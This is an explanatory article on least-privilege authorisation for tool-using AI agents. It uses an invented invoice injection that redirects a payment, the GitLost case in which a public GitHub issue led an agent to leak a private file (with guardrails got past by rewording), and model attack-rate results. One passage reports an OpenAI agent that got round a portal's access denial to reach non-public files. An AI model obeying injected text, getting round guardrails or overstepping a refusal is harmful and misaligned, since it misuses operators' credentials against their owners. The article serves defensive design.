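# Least-privilege authorisation for tool-using AI agents: trusted configuration versus agent-supplied resource names

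## Tool calls, permissions and the confused deputy

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model proposes. The model may propose to read a file, send an email, change a code repository or pay a bill. For each action it must supply a resource name, such as a path, an address or an account number, which identifies the resource but doesn't grant access to it. Access comes from a credential, which is a key or token that the operator (the organisation or person who deploys the agent and sets its limits) has stored with the software. That credential often gives access to much more than the task requires. Least-privilege authorisation means letting each task use only the resources it needs.

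Agents spend much of their time reading untrusted content, meaning web pages, emails and documents that neither the user nor the operator vouches for. Anyone who writes such a text can put instructions in it, and when the model follows them as if the user had given them, security researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker who can influence a resource name in this way can choose what the operator's credential acts on. Programmers had much the same problem on shared computers in the 1970s, and researchers on agents still use the name it later acquired, the confused deputy.

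### From the model's output to a payment

In an invented example, an employee asks a company's agent to pay supplier V-104's invoice of 1,840 euros. The company's supplier register lists V-104's account as A-7731, but the invoice contains an instruction to pay A-9902 instead. The payment tool's credential authorises payments to any account.

*How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The operator's application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a schema that specifies the tool's arguments and their types. To use a tool, the model replies with a tool call, a structured message that contains the tool's name and arguments. The application reads the arguments, runs the operation and returns the result to the model as further input.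 The cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call. OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Function calling*, divides the same cycle into five steps.

If the model goes along with the line in the invoice, its tool call might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "make_payment",
  "arguments": {
    "to_account": "A-9902",
    "amount_eur": 1840,
    "reference": "Invoice, supplier V-104"
  }
}
```

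The account and the amount are authority-bearing arguments because they determine which resource the call affects and how much money it sends. A different string in `to_account` sends the money to somebody else. The reference is content, and a mistake in it only makes the bookkeeping harder.

Nothing has happened yet at this stage, so the operator can place an enforcement point between the model's message and the bank. An enforcement point is a component outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call before it runs. This works for tools that the operator's own code executes, which according to Anthropic account for the vast majority of tool use. It works less well for the few tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search, web fetching and code execution. These operations have usually finished by the time the application sees the response, so the operator's code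 cannot refuse individual calls. The operator instead decides beforehand whether to enable the tool at all.

Many agents also use a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, to connect to tool servers that other people maintain. *Tools* (2026), the part of the protocol's specification that governs tool calls, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model discovers and invokes them based on its own reading of the context. Each request to the server contains the tool's name, the arguments, and some required metadata about the protocol version and the client. None of those required fields records where an argument's value came from, so a payment server that receives A-9902 cannot use them to determine whether the number came from the company's register or from the bottom of a PDF.

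### A valid argument and an authorised one

When a customer makes a payment on a bank's website, the same person proves their identity and chooses the payee. Agents separate these roles. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that the actor that chooses an action, the user who requested the task, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. In the invoice case, all four are different: the model chooses the account, the employee asked for the payment, the agent's software holds the credential, and the bank receives an instruction with a valid credential.

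The bank can therefore authenticate the request without learning whether anyone authorised it. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder define authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorising as granting a principal access to something. A principal is the entity that holds permissions and is accountable for their use. Surapani and colleagues apply this distinction to agents, arguing that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may perform this action for this person and this task. Ordinary credentials do little to establish that permission. Anyone who has a static API key can use it, and the service cannot distinguish a call the agent was meant to make from one that an attacker's text provoked. Tokens under OAuth, the common standard for giving software limited access to an account,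 have scopes, but a scope such as `email.send` does not restrict who may receive the email.

The two candidate accounts in the invented case fare as follows.

| Question | A-7731 | A-9902 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the value fit the tool's schema? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it a working bank account? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the bank recognise the credential? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the credential pay this account? | Yes | Yes |
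| Has the company registered this account for V-104? | Yes | No |

The first four rows concern validity, and A-9902 passes them all. Model providers have put real work into the top row. OpenAI's strict mode makes the model's arguments adhere reliably to the schema, which saves developers from malformed calls, but A-9902 fits the schema as well as A-7731 does. The Model Context Protocol specification lists validating all tool inputs and implementing proper access controls as separate requirements for servers, and input validation does not provide any of the access control.

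Only the last row distinguishes the accounts, and its answer is in the company's register, outside the tool call. The register can serve as trusted configuration, meaning rules that the operator writes and stores where neither the model nor anything it reads can change them. If an invoice could lead the agent to edit the register, the last row would be no better than the others for distinguishing the accounts.

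V-104 may really have changed banks, and the company would then have reason to update its register after its usual checks. The line in the invoice would still not be an authorisation, because the sender of a bill has no authority over which accounts the payer's software may pay.

### Three principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder list eight principles for the design of protection mechanisms. Three bear directly on the payment.

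*Least privilege* means that every program and user works with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, since fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. The agent in the example has far more privilege than it needs. Its task scope, meaning the actions and resources permitted for this task, is one payment of 1,840 euros to one account, but its credential lets it pay anyone.

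*Complete mediation* requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that the designer needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, and should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the permissions may have changed in between. Surapani and colleagues use the principle to argue for deciding authorisation at each tool call instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. The object that needs protecting here is the money that could go to a particular account, so the check has to cover the argument as well as the tool. If it covers only whether the agent may use `make_payment`, it will allow payments to both accounts.

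Under *fail-safe defaults*, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They argue that a mistake in a mechanism that grants explicit permission tends to block something legitimate, so somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Suppose the company only blocked accounts on a list of known fraudsters. A-9902, opened last week, would not be on the list, and the company would learn of the payment when V-104 wrote to ask where its money was. If the company permits only registered accounts, the typical mistake is a genuine supplier missing from the register, which delays a payment until someone fixes the entry. The same reasoning applies when a check breaks down, for instance because the register is offline.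 A system that refuses in that situation is said to fail closed.

The tutorial treats these principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a violation signals potential trouble and calls for careful review. But Saltzer and Schroeder say that a feature that prevents mistakes has little value as protection if someone can deliberately bypass it. An instruction in the agent's prompt to pay only registered accounts seems to be such a feature. It may well reduce errors, but an attacker can argue against it in text that the same model reads.

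### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the classic case, which Hardy calls "a nearly true story" with inessential details changed. It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, FORT, in the directory SYSX by typing `RUN (SYSX)FORT`, and could add the name of a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's staff had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used. It wrote these to a file in the same directory, (SYSX)STAT, whose name was fixed in its code. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own home directory.

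SYSX also held the company's billing records, in (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had its licence. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, which were lost.

A filename does not show whether a request is proper, because the same name can be harmless from an administrator and ruinous from a customer. Most programmers would still try checking the filename first, and Hardy considers several such checks. The compiler could refuse names in other people's directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but that directory name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to the directory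 might want output there. It could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one was added.

Hardy also insists that the code for debugging output was correct when first written. It became wrong when the staff added the licence elsewhere, for a different purpose. To foresee this, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

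He traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. The customer who typed the command lent it his own authority, and the licence gave it authority over SYSX. The compiler was supposed to use the licence to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority to use for each. The operating system allowed it to open a file if either authority was sufficient. A deputy is a program that acts for others in this way, and a confused deputy is one that has been led to use its own authority on behalf of someone who should not have it.

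Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by stating which of its two authorities it was using. A request to open (SYSX)BILL on the customer's authority would then fail. The patch proved inadequate because some applications needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The general rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. New permissions opened holes in programs that had been secure, and new restrictions broke legitimate programs.

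A narrower licence would also have helped. The compiler needed to write to one file in SYSX but was allowed to write to all of them, which breached least privilege. Had the licence covered only (SYSX)STAT, the billing records would have survived. But a customer could still have named (SYSX)STAT as the destination for debugging output and destroyed the statistics, and Hardy notes that this file needs protection as well. Similarly, limiting the credential to registered suppliers would block payment to A-9902, but text in an invoice could still redirect V-104's 1,840 euros to another registered supplier. Least privilege reduces the number of resources an attacker can target, but the attacker can still choose among them.

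### Names that carry no permission

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and permits its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would hand over a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. The compiler would then write the statistics through its own capability and the debugging text through the customer's. A customer with no capability for (SYSX)BILL would have none to hand over, and the compiler would not need to inspect any filenames. Hardy had a stake in this remedy because he worked at Key Logic, which made the capability-based operating system KeyKOS. He gives no figures for his claims that such systems were usually smaller than conventional ones and performed excellently, but his diagnosis does not depend on those claims.

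Fifteen years later, *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) explained why access control lists, the more common design, are prone to the confused deputy problem. Permissions can be drawn as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in each cell. An access control list is a column stored with the resource, such as the list of people who may read a file. A capability list is a row stored with the program, such as the list of files it may read. Because both designs represent the same table, many people had concluded that they were equivalent.

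Miller and colleagues reply that the references point in opposite directions. An access control list points from a resource to its permitted users, so a program needs a separate system of names, such as file paths, to refer to the resource, and anyone can supply a name. A capability points from the program to the resource, so it can both identify the resource and convey permission to use it. They call this property "No Designation Without Authority", meaning that nobody can designate a resource to a program without also conveying the right to use it. In their analysis, no system of access control lists can have this property. When a program receives names and permissions separately, it has to match them itself and may apply one party's permission to a resource named by another, as happened with (SYSX)BILL.

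Miller and colleagues call the kind of authority the compiler used *ambient authority*, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. On Unix, a program opening a file gives only the path and the mode of access, and whether the request succeeds depends on the account the program runs under. They compare this to a world of doors without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. A visitor on an employer's business cannot ask for only the doors the employer may use to open.

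Requiring programs to choose a key removes ambient authority but not the danger. A program that tries every key it holds until one works has the same problem as Hardy's compiler. The program has to remember what each key is for, which is easier when the key arrives with the request it belongs to. Even then, Miller and colleagues acknowledge, no security model can stop people from writing bad programs. They claim that making designation and authority inseparable prevents one common failure, in which a malicious party designates a resource it has no right to. They support this claim by comparing the properties of different designs and give no incident counts.

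They also retell Hardy's story in a simplified form, in which the compiler has write access to the billing file because its job includes recording bills. This version shows more clearly than the original that the compiler uses only access it should have, and that its only error is using that access for the wrong purpose.

### When the deputy is a language model

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes through distributed systems and agents, reduces the problem to four conditions. There is a user $U$, a deputy $D$ and a privilege $(o, r)$, the right $r$ over the object $o$, such that

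$$(o,r) \notin Priv(U), \qquad (o,r) \in Priv(D),$$

and $U$ sends $D$ a request, in consequence of which $D$ exercises the privilege. Tymshare's customer, the compiler and the right to write to (SYSX)BILL fit exactly.

With agents, it is less obvious who $U$ should be. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines $U$ as the authenticated user who started the task. In its example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access to show all salaries, and the agent does so. Under this definition, the remedy is for the agent to act with the user's permissions instead of its own wider ones.

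That remedy does not prevent the invoice payment if the employee may pay any account. The employee did nothing wrong, and by this definition there is no confused deputy. The party without the privilege is whoever wrote the line about A-9902. If that person takes the place of $U$, all four conditions hold: they cannot spend the company's money, the agent can, the line reaches the agent as a request, and a payment follows. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the threat in this broader way, as injected content that redirects an agent's legitimate authority towards the attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *DelegateGuard* (2026) likewise treats it as the classic confused deputy problem, which attackers now exploit through content that someone asked the agent to read. The broader definition is more useful here because an operator thinking only of the salary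 case could match the agent's permissions to the employee's and assume that this solved the problem.

Matching each name to the right authority was easier in Hardy's compiler than it is with a language model. The compiler's code contained the name of the statistics file, and the customer's filename came in through a separate input, so a programmer who had the hat-switching call knew which authority to use for each name. A language model takes in the employee's request, the register entry and the line in the invoice together, as text, and produces one string for `to_account` that doesn't show which of the three it came from.

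The model also cannot hold a capability in Hardy's sense, because it outputs only text, and an attacker can write text too. Servers may issue handles, which are opaque identifiers for use in later calls. For an authenticated server, the Model Context Protocol specification describes a handle as "a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's right to it on every call. The software around the model has to link names to permissions, and it does not always do so. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) concerns confused-deputy failures in frameworks for building agents. In the invoice example, a component that the invoice cannot influence has to hold the record that V-104 goes with A-7731, and check the request against it before anything is sent to the bank.

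## How untrusted content widens an agent's reach

The line in V-104's invoice can do harm without changing any permission, because the payment credential already covers the attacker's account, A-9902. The line only has to get the agent to choose that account. If the company began checking accounts against its register, an attacker would look for a way to get A-9902 into the register through the agent. The agent would then be influencing the rules that decide which resources it may use.

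A little notation makes the difference exact. Let $K$ be the set of calls that the agent's credentials permit, $P$ the set that the operator's rules permit, and $T$ the task scope. A call takes effect only if it is in both $K$ and $P$, so the calls that an attacker can hope for are

$$(K \cap P) \setminus T.$$

An attacker who substitutes one resource for another chooses from the calls already in this set, while one who influences the rules makes $P$ larger, which may add calls to the set. If the operator has written no rules about arguments, $P$ contains every possible argument, and only the credential limits the attacker's choice.

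### A public issue and a private repository

GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories. On most public ones, anyone with an account can open an issue, which is a bug report or a request. GitHub's Agentic Workflows let a team describe an automation in plain English. When a chosen event occurs in the repository, an agent running on Claude or GitHub Copilot reads the relevant material, calls tools and responds.

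*GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) describes how an issue in a public repository led an agent to disclose a file from a private one. Levi works for Noma, a security company that sells access controls for agents. The workflow started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body, could post a comment in reply, and had read access to the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma's researchers opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. After an automation assigned it, the agent fetched the README files from a public and a private repository and posted both in a public comment. The workflow ran on GitHub's live service, but the repositories were Noma's own test projects, so no company lost secrets.

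The agent stayed within its permissions throughout, since the operator had allowed it to read the private repository and to comment on the public one. The mistake was to assume that a resource suitable for some of the agent's tasks is suitable for all of them. Somebody presumably let the workflow read across repositories for a purpose other than answering a stranger's issue.

When GitHub (2026) opened the service for public preview in June, it listed read-only permissions by default, a sandboxed container, a firewall and output validation as safeguards. Read-only access did not help because reading the data was the harmful step, and the data left in a comment, which the workflow was meant to produce. Levi also reports that GitHub had guardrails against this kind of leak. The researchers got past them by varying the wording until the model complied, so the guardrails evidently relied at least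 partly on the model refusing.

Noma's account makes the exposure sound wider than it probably was. Levi writes that an attacker only had to open an issue in a public repository of an organisation that uses these workflows. According to GitHub's documentation page *Cross-Repository Operations*, the agent's tools can by default read the current repository and all public ones, but they can read other private repositories only if the operator supplies an additional credential. An organisation that never supplied one would not have had this problem. The tools also have a setting that restricts them to listed repositories, and its documented value `current` restricts them to the repository in which the workflow runs. With that value, the GitHub tools would not have fetched the private README, however the issue was worded.

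Another setting withholds content from the agent if the content's author ranks below a chosen level of trust. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes levels that run from merged code down to blocked users. This setting could keep a stranger's issue away from the agent, but it would also block strangers' bug reports that a team wants the agent to sort.

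Noma reported its findings to GitHub. It advised treating all user-controlled content as untrusted, giving agents the minimum permissions, restricting what they can post publicly, and sanitising input before the agent reads it, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*. The permission and posting limits would hold even if the model followed the attacker's text, whereas sanitising depends on recognising that text. Noma also proposed a documentation note on the danger of sharing keys between repositories. GitHub had not added it by 8 July, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*.

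GitHub tells workflow authors that the controls are configurable and that they must review permissions, tools and network access before deployment, but warns that "even then things can still go wrong". The service has since left preview. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, so they still depend on how each team configures its workflow.

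The pattern is at least a year older than Noma's demonstration. In May 2025, Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* reported that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner had used a public issue to make an agent working through GitHub's official Model Context Protocol server disclose private information about its user. Willison calls the combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". The trifecta is a good test for leaks, but it doesn't cover every misuse of a credential, since the payment to A-9902 requires no private data.

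### When the resource is itself a credential

Some of the files an agent can read contain keys, so it is a mistake to assume that they hold only data. An agent that obtains a key can make calls that its original credentials did not permit, which means $K$ grows as well.

Microsoft (2026) found a way to expose credentials in Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent inside GitHub's automation system. The software removed credentials from the environment of commands that the agent ran, but its file-reading tool was not under the same sandbox. That tool could open a system file that exposed the workflow's Anthropic API key and potentially other credentials. A file path is therefore an authority-bearing argument, just as an account number is. Anthropic has since blocked access to such files.

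GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an ordinary GitHub action runs in the same trust domain, so a rogue agent can reach authentication secrets, interfere with tool servers and contact arbitrary hosts. *GitInject* (2026) ran attacks against real GitHub workflows and found that agents from all four providers it tested were susceptible to at least one attack in their default configuration. It traced the most critical weaknesses to where a standard checkout step stores its credential.

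### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

Many developers use a framework's code to pass tool calls from the model to the tool. In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher, published *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, an audit of three such frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He read the public source code at fixed versions to find out whether each framework, by default, checks a tool call's actual argument values against a policy before the tool runs, and refuses the call if the check fails.

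He distinguishes *capability gating*, which controls which tools an agent has, from *per-call authorisation*, which determines whether a call with particular arguments may go ahead for this user in this session. Here "capability" means an ability, not one of Hardy's unforgeable references.

All three stacks had capability gating. None had a default check on argument values that would fail closed.

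LangChain takes the tool name from the model's output, finds the tool with that name and runs it with the model's input. LangGraph does much the same. The shared code usually validates the shape of the input, but it does not then check the values against a policy before running the tool. Developers can attach callbacks, which are functions the framework calls when a tool runs, but a callback's return value does not reliably stop the tool from running. Developers can also add a step in which a person approves tool calls, but the framework does not include one by default.

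LlamaIndex's multi-agent workflow checks that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. If the tool does not exist, the framework sends the model a "not found" message and records no security event. Human approval is required only if the tool's developer built it in.

The Stripe toolkit, which handles money, has somewhat more protection. A developer can list the permitted kinds of action and use a restricted Stripe key. Within those limits, the public code passes on the amount, currency, customer and redirect address that the model supplies. Stripe also runs a remote server for agents, and Mellafe Zuvic makes no claim about the checks inside it.

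He confirmed the gap by running code as well as reading it. He gave LangChain's normal dispatch code a fixed tool call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and the change went through on a simulated payment service. A companion test with LlamaIndex gave the same result. The fixed call stood in for one from a manipulated model, so the tests show what the frameworks do with a bad call, not how often a model will produce one. He did not attack any live service and does not claim that the frameworks contain registrable vulnerabilities.

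A framework cannot know which accounts a company has registered, so frameworks leave that policy to the developer. But a framework doesn't have to let a payment tool run when no list of accounts exists. It could block tools with serious effects until the developer has supplied a rule or explicitly declined to. That default would annoy people building prototypes, which may be why frameworks avoid it. Mellafe Zuvic has a stake in this, since the same paper introduces ScopeGate, his own component for making these checks.

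The finding applies to the versions he read, such as release 0.14.23 of LlamaIndex. A developer using a later release would need to read the code between validation and execution to find out whether the check is still missing.

### How often models attempt the unauthorised call

The missing check would matter less if models rarely produced unauthorised calls. Mellafe Zuvic also reports a companion test of 27 models, in which injected text asked for a dangerous action and presented it as necessary to the user's task. A trial counted against the model if it issued the unauthorised call or reproduced a planted secret string exactly. The tests ran in a sandbox, so the attack success rate measures attempts, which become breaches only if no control between the model and the resource blocks them.

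The mean rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models of the kind companies might choose for high-volume work, and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. Individual results varied widely. Two of the cheaper models, gpt-4o-mini and glm-4.5-air, made the attempt every time, while the flagships glm-5.2 and gemini-3.1-pro-preview had rates of 0.087 and zero.

A separate set of runs compared this kind of attack with a crude one that asked for the same action without the pretext.

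| Model | Crude request | Request presented as part of the task | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| glm-4.7 | 0.283 | 1.000 | 46 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 0.000 | 0.571 | 70 |
| mistral-large | 0.027 | 0.459 | 74 |
| Latam-GPT, in English | 0.320 | 0.520 | 58 |
| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 0.240 | 0.040 | 60 |

Testing gemma-3-12b-it only with crude requests would have made it look immune. But the pretext did not always help the attacker. For Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, the increase in English was not statistically significant, and in Spanish the rate fell. The test used a compressed version of that model with native tool calling disabled, so the fall may reflect difficulty producing well-formed calls.

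These figures support only a modest conclusion. The comparison between cheap and flagship models has no paired confidence interval, and both groups contain models with unusually high rates, so the roughly threefold difference between the means should not be treated as a constant. The paired runs use one author's scenarios, deliver the injected text in only one way, and last a single turn. An attacker who can adapt over several turns might succeed more often, and models released since June might be more or less vulnerable.

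Even the lower rates would be poor grounds for leaving the decision to the model. Suppose each of ten different attacks had an independent chance of 0.087 of producing an unauthorised call, the rate for glm-5.2. The probability that at least one would succeed is

$$1 - (1 - 0.087)^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

This is only an illustration, because real attacks on one model are not independent. But writing text takes little effort, and an attacker who can open one issue can usually open ten.

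### When the agent can influence the rules

A company that adds a check on argument values also has to ask where the check gets its information. Attackers could exploit any input to the decision that the agent can write to, directly or through something it produces. There are four common cases, each based on a different mistaken assumption.

A company with hundreds of suppliers might ask a model to write the policy by listing permitted accounts from the documents in a task folder. The list protects the company only if whoever writes it is independent of whoever wants to get around it. If the folder contains the doctored invoice, the model may put A-9902 on the list, and the check will then approve the payment even though it is working correctly.

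Mellafe Zuvic calls such a design circular, because the injection that corrupts the call can also corrupt the limits on it. He rules out taking any part of a policy from a model's output at any stage, including rules drafted before deployment, values loaded at the start of a session and later updates. The policy must also stay fixed for the whole conversation. He is this strict because a model may have a backdoor in its weights, a hidden response to some trigger phrase, and keeping untrusted documents away from such a model does not make the policies it writes trustworthy.

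The rule is burdensome because people or ordinary databases must supply every entry. It also excludes designs in which a model proposes limits after reading only the user's request. An attacker who controls only the invoice cannot influence those limits, so the rule is stricter than necessary for that threat.

**The settings are stored where the agent can write.** Coding agents edit files as part of their job, and developers often keep configuration in the same folder as the code. If an operator stores the agent's limits there, permission to edit the project also lets the agent edit those limits, though the operator assumes it does not. The agent can then add an exception and make a call that the old rules would have blocked. The same thing can happen remotely if the enforcement point downloads its policy from an address where the agent can publish.

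GitHub's design partly separates trusted configuration from untrusted content. An author writes a workflow in a text file, and a command validates it and generates a second file, which GitHub says the automation system executes. Someone who later opens an issue can influence what the agent tries to do, but not which repositories its token covers. In Noma's demonstration, the issue text did not change the configuration, but led the agent to use access that the configuration already permitted. The separation lasts only while the agent cannot change those files.

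**The agent declares its own purpose.** Some access decisions depend on why a person wants the data. A payment tool might likewise have a `purpose` argument and accept a new account if the purpose is "supplier changed banks". This check is unreliable because the same model writes both the purpose and the rest of the request, so injected text can supply the reason along with the account. Noma's issue included a plausible business reason, and the higher rates in the table for three of the models came from giving the injected request a purpose. A declared purpose should not be able to turn a refusal into permission, but it can still be useful in a log, where an investigator can compare it with what the user asked for.

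**The agent discovers new tools.** Under the Model Context Protocol, an agent can learn from a server which tools are available, and these may include tools added after the operator reviewed the list and wrote the policy. Suppose the company's rules restrict which accounts `make_payment` can pay, and a server adds `schedule_transfer`. If the enforcement point applies rules only to tools it recognises and lets the others through, the agent can use the new tool to pay A-9902 without anyone having changed a rule. Refusing every tool that has no rule closes this gap but causes some delay whenever a useful tool appears. The descriptions of new tools also need care, because the model reads them and they come from whoever runs the server.

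### Exceeding a limit without an attacker

An agent can also exceed its authorisation when nobody has tried to mislead it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent had been researching public medical spending. OpenAI said its models had "attempted to look up answers" and had taken actions the company did not intend. The published accounts mention no attacker or planted instruction.

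BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI was training models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. When the portal denied the agent's request for information, the agent found a way around the denial and reached files that were not public. Officials said the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual patient records, and OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent accessed any patient records. OpenAI learned of the incident in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September.

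In the GitHub case, Noma's agent had permission to read the private repository, whereas the Medicare portal had refused OpenAI's agent's request. Anyone who lets an agent browse freely and relies on other people's websites to refuse improper requests is assuming that the agent will stop when refused. A filter for injected instructions would probably not have helped in the Medicare case either, since no injected instructions have been reported.

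A list of permitted websites might not have been enough. The agent accessed both public and non-public files on the same portal, so a rule that allowed the portal's address could have allowed both. It also visited three other Australian government websites, where officials said its access was authorised, and a research task like this may need sites that nobody thought to list. The operator could instead have configured the enforcement point to stop the agent, or require a person's approval, after a website denied it access. That would interrupt a lot of harmless browsing, since websites block automated visitors for many reasons. It would also miss any workaround where the agent was never explicitly refused.

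## Checking each call against configuration the agent cannot change

A company can stop the payment to A-9902 by checking every proposed payment against a list of permitted accounts before the payment tool runs. This check takes a few lines of code. Preventing the agent from influencing the list is harder, as is ensuring that the tool acts on the same account or file that the check approved.

### What makes configuration trusted

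*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* presents Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate, which checks each call against a policy that the operator writes and stores where the agent cannot change it. The policy has to stay fixed during a conversation, so ScopeGate must load it before the model reads anything an attacker could have written.

His ban on policy entries that come from a model's output also covers indirect routes, which are easy to overlook. Suppose the purchasing department uses an AI assistant to read emails from new suppliers and enter their bank details in the register. Months later, an engineer copies the accounts from the register into the payment agent's policy. A person wrote the policy file, and the payment agent cannot edit it, but some of its entries are still the output of a model that read untrusted emails. To comply, the company would have to get those account numbers another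 way, such as by phoning each supplier on a number it already had.

The earlier notation shows exactly why a model that sets its own limits makes the check circular. $P$ is the set of calls that the operator's rules permit. Let $x$ be the untrusted text that the model reads. If $P$ does not depend on $x$, an attacker can try any text at all and still never get a call outside $P$ past the check. If a model writes the rules after reading $x$, they become $P(x)$, and the attacker can aim for any call in

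$$\bigcup_{x} P(x),$$

which contains every call that some text could persuade the model to permit, probably including the payment to A-9902. Giving the job of writing rules to a second model doesn't help if it reads the same invoice.

Commercial products are less strict. AWS's guidance page *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends a deterministic check outside the model before each tool runs, but it also lets operators generate the rules from natural-language descriptions. Mellafe Zuvic's condition excludes rules generated by a language model, even if the model reads only an engineer's description. *ToolFence* (2026) would also fail this condition, because an isolated model writes the limits for each request before any untrusted content arrives. A person reviewing the generated rules will catch some mistakes, but cannot tell that A-9902 is the wrong account without comparing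 it with a source that no model wrote.

Freezing the policy also delays revocations. If the company drops supplier V-104 at noon, an agent that started a conversation at nine can still pay that supplier. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, suggest recording which version of a permission authorised each operation and checking whether anyone has since revoked it. An operator could combine the two ideas by letting policy changes during a conversation remove permissions but never add them.

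The agent must not be able to choose which policy applies to it. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau et al., 2026) describes a system in which the platform attaches the agent's identity to each call, separately from the arguments the model writes. If the agent supplied its own identity, it could escape its limits by omitting its name or giving another agent's. The data's owner writes a policy that sets the maximum access, and a second policy for each agent can only narrow it. A developer's mistake in the second policy may leave the agent with more access than it needs, but never more than the data's owner allowed.

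### ScopeGate's checks in order

No model takes part in ScopeGate's decision. It receives the proposed call and some trusted context from the application, then runs these checks and stops at the first failure:

1. **Listed tool.** The policy must have an entry for the tool. This blocks misspelt names and tools that the agent discovered after the operator wrote the policy.
2. **Permitted argument values.** For each argument that the policy restricts, the value must be on that argument's list.
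3. **Money ceiling.** For a payment or refund, the amount must be a finite number between zero and the ceiling.
4. **Idempotency key.** If the policy requires a key for this tool, the trusted context must contain one.

A call that passes all four goes ahead. If any step produces an error, for example because the amount is a list instead of a number, ScopeGate refuses the call.

An idempotency key is an identifier that stays the same when software repeats a request. If the bank makes a payment but the confirmation gets lost and the agent tries again, a bank that supports these keys recognises the repeat and does not pay twice. ScopeGate only requires a key to be present, so the protection depends on the bank and on how the application issues keys. Zhou and Zhang point out that conventional schemes assume software resends the same request after a timeout, whereas an agent may change the arguments,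 split the request or switch to another tool, and the new attempt may not carry the original key. The application would do better to tie the key to the employee's instruction to pay this invoice than to each call the model produces.

For V-104's invoice, the company might write this policy:

```yaml
make_payment:
  permitted_values:
    to_account: [A-7731]
  amount_field: amount_eur
  ceiling: 5000
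  side_effecting: true
  needs_idempotency_key: true
```

The checks would then treat various calls as follows.

| Proposed call | Result |
|---|---|
| `schedule_transfer`, 1,840 euros to A-7731 | Refused: the tool is not listed |
| `make_payment`, 1,840 euros to A-9902 | Refused: the account is not permitted |
| `make_payment`, 5,200 euros to A-7731 | Refused: the amount exceeds the ceiling |
| `make_payment`, 1,840 euros to A-7731, no key | Refused: the key is missing |
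| `make_payment`, 1,840 euros to A-7731, with a key | Allowed |
| `make_payment`, 4,900 euros to A-7731, with a key | Allowed |

The last payment is wrong, because V-104 billed only 1,840 euros. The model might have misread the total or followed an instruction in the invoice to add a fictitious fee. Either way, the company overpays by 3,060 euros and ScopeGate records a permitted call. The operator set the ceiling at 5,000 euros to allow for V-104's larger bills, and no single ceiling can match every bill. A limit of 1,840 euros would have to come from a policy written for this one request.

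The ceiling applies to each call separately, so three payments of 4,900 euros with three different keys would all pass, for a total of 14,700 euros. To enforce a total, the enforcement point would have to keep a running record. Zhou and Zhang add that it must check the remaining allowance and reserve part of it in one indivisible step, or two agents working in parallel could both spend the same remaining money.

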